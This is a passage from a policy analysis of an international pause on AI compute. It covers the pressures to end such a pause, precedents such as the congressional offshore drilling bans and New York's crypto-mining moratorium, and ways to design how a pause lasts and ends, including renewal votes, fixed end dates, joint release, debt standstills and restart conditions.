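Pressure to end the pause early may fade with time. If hardware progress continues, the one-year-old H100 in the earlier example could earn less over its remaining life with each year that passes, and after five idle years its owner would gain nothing by restarting it. By then the weakest companies would have gone bankrupt and their engineers would have found other jobs. The groups that had fought hardest to end the pause would have shrunk, and the owners of permitted machines would have grown richer.

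Officials also risk more blame for allowing a restart than for waiting another year, because everyone will know who signed the order if an AI system causes a disaster, while nobody can name the patients whom a delayed drug would have saved. Japan's long nuclear shutdown shows how separate, reasonable demands for more safety can add up to years of delay.

A ban can last for decades without a permanent law. Congress blocked new oil leasing off parts of California through a clause in the spending bill for 1982. It renewed the clause every year, extending it to most of the Atlantic and Pacific coasts, and let it lapse only in 2008, after oil prices reached a record. Most of the eastern Gulf of Mexico stayed closed under a separate congressional ban even after Interior Secretary Ken Salazar let deepwater drilling resume elsewhere, according to the Department of the Interior's *Salazar Announces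 Revised OCS Leasing Program*.

Keeping the machines off six months longer than necessary would cost the world between about $214 billion and $1.7 trillion, according to the earlier estimates. Restarting too soon could waste everything already spent on the pause and expose people to the danger it was meant to prevent. Which mistake is worse depends on how likely and how severe that danger is, and experts disagree widely about both.

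### Making a pause last, and making it end

**Authorization that lapses** can favor either side, depending on what happens when nobody acts. Under Buterin's scheme the chips stop unless three bodies sign every week, so inaction keeps them off. If each body has an independent 80 percent chance of agreeing to a restart, the chance that all three agree is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51 percent.

A pause order could instead expire unless lawmakers renew it. The next table shows the chance that such an order lasts two years, assuming each vote is independent.

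| Length of each term | Renewals needed | Each vote 95 percent likely to pass | Each vote 90 percent likely to pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 | 95 percent | 90 percent |
| Three months | 7 | 70 percent | 48 percent |
| One month | 23 | 31 percent | 9 percent |

Frequent votes give opponents many chances to end the pause, and owners would have less reason to prepare for the full two years. The votes aren't independent, since lawmakers who renew an order once will often do so again, but the pause still seems more likely to last with one renewal after the first year than with monthly votes.

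With **a fixed end date**, owners know how much cash they need and investors can value idle machines. But the pause then ends whether or not governments have used the time well. New York's two-year limit on cryptocurrency mining permits ran until November 2024, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). The law required a study of mining's environmental effects by November 2023, but Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the state still hadn't finished it a month before the limit expired. A compute pause could likewise end on schedule with its safety work incomplete.

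**Joint release by several states** would help a government resist domestic lobbying, because the government couldn't lawfully restart the machines alone. But each government could demand something in return for its consent, and one with few accelerators could ask for a lot because it would lose little by waiting. Joint release also couldn't physically stop a government from breaking the seals.

A debt standstill removes neoclouds' most urgent reason to demand a restart. But it moves the pressure to lenders and could make a pause too easy to prolong. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by giving the standstill the same expiry date as the pause and requiring a separate vote to extend the standstill.

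In Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example, a law against building there would have avoided the need for dams. This suggests adopting a rule before any pause begins that limits data centers' debt or requires them to hold cash reserves. A twelve-month reserve for the reference campus would be $437 million, or about 11 percent of its construction cost. Requiring reserves would make new sites more expensive, and owners would object to paying for an emergency that might never come.

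**Conditions for restart** let the length of a pause depend on what people learn. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set different responses to different circumstances if policymakers choose them in advance. The drilling order set its conditions loosely, so Salazar still had to judge how much progress was enough. Conditions that owners can meet, such as installing a tested chip lock, are easier to judge than a demand for proof that future AI will be safe. Nobody may ever be able to provide that proof, so demanding it could make a temporary pause permanent.

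A law could combine these measures by setting a two-year term, allowing early release only if an independent reviewer confirmed that published conditions had been met, and letting the participating governments jointly extend the pause up to twice, by six months each time. After three years, the machines would restart unless governments made a new agreement. A single government could then end the pause by refusing to sign, even if the danger remained.
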